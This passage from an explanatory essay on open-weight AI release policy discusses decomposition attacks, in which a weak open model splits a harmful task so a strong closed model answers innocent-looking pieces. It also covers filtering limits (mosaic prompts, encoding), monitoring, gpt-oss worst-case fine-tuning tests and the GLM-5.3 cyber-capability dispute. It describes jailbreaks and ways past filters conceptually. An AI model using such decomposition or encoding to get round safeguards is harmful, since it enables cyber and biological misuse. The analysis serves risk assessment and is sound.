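*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing the scrutiny of an open-weight release on how it compares with the most capable closed models. It was written for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Releases that surpass the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation, including outside audits. Releases level with them would go through standardised tests. Those well below them would get only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the developer community.

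The helpers that provided the strongest evidence that pairing works would mostly fall into that last group. Llama 2 70B almost never succeeded on vulnerable code by itself, and Qwen2.5-7B scored close to chance on the biology questions until it could consult GPT-5. A rule based on distance from the frontier therefore gives the least attention to the models for which solo tests are most misleading.

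One reply is that such helpers are already plentiful, and much stronger ones are available too. In June 2026 Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. For an attacker who can already use a model like that, one more weak release changes very little. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

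This reply is convincing for most weak models, and auditing every one of them would be a poor use of effort. It doesn't cover a small model that is unusually good at using another model's answers, or one that makes it possible to run a capable helper on ordinary hardware. A model's distance from the frontier doesn't show whether it has either property. A simplified evaluation could check for both by pairing the new model with one strong closed model and comparing the result with that of the best helper of similar size already available.

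Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable. They advise developers to review periodically whether to change the release threshold. If developers reviewed only open-weight models, they would miss increases in risk from closed models, because a single new closed frontier model can make every existing helper more useful.

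## Does harm from combined models undercut the claim that a single model is safe?

A model-level safety claim is a claim that one model, tested by itself, does not enable a given harm. In the notation of the threat model, the attacker's set *M* contains only that model, and the tester reports that the attacker's success rate, *v*({*m*}), stays below some limit. The claim holds only for a particular harm, attacker and version of the model. For an open-weight release, the tester should remove the model's refusals before testing it.

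Decomposition attacks don't refute the claim that a single model is safe on its own. Pairing Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B did not change the fact that Opus alone produced no vulnerable code. But releasing a model that does not enable the harm alone can still add risk, depending on which models attackers already have.

Testing a single model can show that it is dangerous, but not that releasing it is safe. An attacker with several models can always ignore some of them, so adding a model never lowers the best success rate, and a harm that one model enables by itself remains possible. Adding a model can raise that rate, though, so a model that passes a test by itself may still enable harm when combined with others.

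### The limits of filtering

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave formal reasons why filtering a model's inputs and outputs can't guarantee safety. They model a filter as a function that passes any text in a permitted set and replaces any other text, for example with a refusal.

Glukhov and colleagues base part of their argument on computability theory. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so no filter can reliably separate malicious programs from harmless ones. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but point out that detecting viruses is hard in practice too.

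They also show that encoding defeats output filters in the worst case. If a model can encode its answers as instructed, any permitted text could be an encoding of a forbidden one. A filter that judges meaning without knowing what the user can decode must then permit everything or nothing.

The argument closest to decomposition concerns what they call mosaic prompts. They write a forbidden text *w* as

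*w* = *S*({*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>*n*</sub>}),

where the *e*<sub>*i*</sub> are permitted pieces and *S* is here the structure that joins them. The attacker requests each piece in a separate conversation, so the filter never sees the structure or the other pieces. A more accurate filter would not help, because each piece really is harmless by itself. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a fictional precedent, in which several robots that may not harm people each do an innocent-looking part of a poisoning.

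If a model is unsafe whenever its outputs can be combined with others to cause harm, then textbooks and the alphabet are unsafe too. Glukhov and colleagues discuss the alphabet example. A model that supplies single letters gives an attacker nothing, because anyone who knows how to arrange the letters already knows the text. A decomposition attack is useful only if the pieces contain something the attacker lacked and the attacker knows how to combine them.

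Measuring uplift therefore distinguishes a dangerous model from a textbook. Attackers already have the textbook, so another copy adds nothing, whereas Opus made Llama 2 70B far more successful. That gain may overstate Opus's contribution, because Jones and colleagues compared the pair with each model alone, not with a helper that could consult a textbook or copy free code.

A helper also reduces how much the attacker has to know, because in the automated version of the attack, the helper decomposes the task.

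### What the model can't know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to lure them to a malicious page or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. A model asked to write it isn't shown the page, so it could reliably refuse to help only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general.

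Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. Developers can still block all nudity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade-off.

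Refusing every harmless-looking piece would hurt legitimate users much more. In the vulnerable-code experiment, Opus was used to write sound programs, which is one of the main reasons people pay for such models. Glukhov and colleagues describe a very strict alternative in which users could choose only from approved inputs and outputs. The model would then be little more than a large lookup table, and checking every combination could still be impractical.

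Safeguards still make attacks less successful. In the biology experiments, GPT-5 left some of the helpers' questions unanswered. An attacker who has to split up a task and gets only some of the answers is worse off than one who can ask for the whole task directly. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse has some use.

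Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from monitoring. An analyst reviewing an account can consider hundreds of requests together and work backwards from an attack that has already happened, while a model has to judge each request as it arrives. If the helper runs on private hardware, only the closed model's provider can monitor requests, and it sees only the innocent-looking part of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted in 2024 that companies had published too little to show how well monitoring works.

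### An argument for opposite policies

The same experiments can be used to argue for or against restricting open-weight models. One argument for restriction is that the helper does the malicious part, which the closed model would have refused, and nobody can withdraw the helper once it has been released. An argument against singling out open-weight models is that the attacker would usually fail without the closed model, which does the difficult part. Narayanan and Kapoor had already suggested that if most defences must lie outside the model, open and closed releases may not differ much in safety.

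Both sides are right that the attack needs both models, so the practical question is which model someone can still keep from attackers. Models that can serve as helpers are already available, which counts against broad restrictions on weak models. But open and closed releases still differ, because only a closed model's developer can tighten its safeguards after release.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

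OpenAI made a model-level safety claim when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company examined whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its safety advisers concluded that even thorough fine-tuning did not bring the model to High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the larger gpt-oss model's level.

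Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They trained the model until it refused almost nothing, then trained it further on biology with web browsing and, separately, on hacking puzzles. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

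On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, which is a weaker claim than "no added risk". They did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so their comparison underestimated what those models could do.

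Wallace and colleagues report no test that combined gpt-oss with a closed model. They did consider decomposition, but as a way of getting help from o3. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from the ordinary version through jailbreaks or harmless-looking questions.

This shortcut is reasonable because if o3 without refusals stays below High, and gpt-oss is worse at almost everything, pairing them probably wouldn't add much. But it only works if o3 is the strongest partner available, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent the month before gpt-oss and was already treating it as High in biology. The shortcut also doesn't account for closed models released later. Wallace and colleagues list combining gpt-oss with other language models among the methods that might have raised its scores.

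They came closest to testing a combination when they trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles that an internal predecessor of o3 had solved, using that model's solutions. This raised the score by no more than four percentage points. Learning from a stronger model's solutions therefore helped little on these puzzles, but an attacker who can consult the stronger model during a task has a different advantage.

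### GLM-5.3 and models that are dangerous alone

The dispute over GLM-5.3 in September and October 2026 was also about releasing open weights, but the worry was that the model might be dangerous on its own. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said in August that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5. At turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

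On 29 September, Anthropic published a critical report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Its main result, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, is that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues also report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. The exploit results matter more than the safeguard comparison, because users with the weights could fine-tune away even much stronger safeguards.

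Other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open model. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had rated the previous version as capable at cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had seen from an open model.

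Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, replied in early October that more than a month after the release there was little public evidence of much change. He thought that even a leak of Mythos would have left the world "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. After a subsequent wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He stressed that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, the research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

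Public evidence is not yet enough to answer this question. Attackers who run a downloaded model leave no logs with Z.ai and have no reason to name their tools, so a lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence of safety. A rise in vulnerability disclosures is also weak evidence of harm, because defenders use the same kinds of models to find and fix flaws.

Several participants have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it compared GLM-5.3 with its own models. Z.ai benefits from high scores. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) contrasts the caution of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei with the position of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run such models. These interests are a reason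 to give extra weight to tests by bodies that sell no models, such as CAISI.

The helper argument matters less for a model like GLM-5.3, since testing the model alone can reveal the danger. GLM-5.3 is weaker at building exploits, and a closed model might help with that, but a request for a working exploit doesn't look innocent, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations. As open models catch up with closed ones in cybersecurity, more releases will probably pose dangers that single-model tests can reveal.

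### Comparing the remedies

Repeatedly testing combinations of models, as Jones and colleagues recommend, would also help developers weigh a model's benefits against its risks. On this view, a model's safety depends partly on what else is available, so a test result can go out of date even if the model never changes.

Developers have little incentive to test combinations of models thoroughly. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a company that builds the strongest attack it can may find a misuse it cannot prevent, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have outside groups lead the testing and use the results to warn defenders early. Outside testers could also try one new model with several companies' products, so that each company would not have to repeat the work.

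Retesting is most useful for closed models, because their developers can act on a bad result. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models.

In a tiered release, a developer gives trusted users access before, or instead of, everyone else. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose for their models most capable of building exploits. With open weights, the restriction ends on the day of release, so it gives defenders only a head start, though that can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and about five months passed before Anthropic warned that an open-weight model had similar abilities.

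Tiered release is much less effective against decomposition attacks. It works when a developer can identify a dangerous ability and restrict it, but a closed model may contribute ordinary programming to a decomposition attack, and no company is likely to reserve that for vetted customers.

Another approach is to strengthen the targets. A July 2026 article in Lawfare argued that governments should focus on tightening cybersecurity, because keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners. Once a software flaw is fixed, attackers can't exploit it, whichever models they combine. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these defences are expensive for the rest of society, and some harms have no comparable defence. For example, a software update can't protect someone from a fake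 sexual image that has already been shared.
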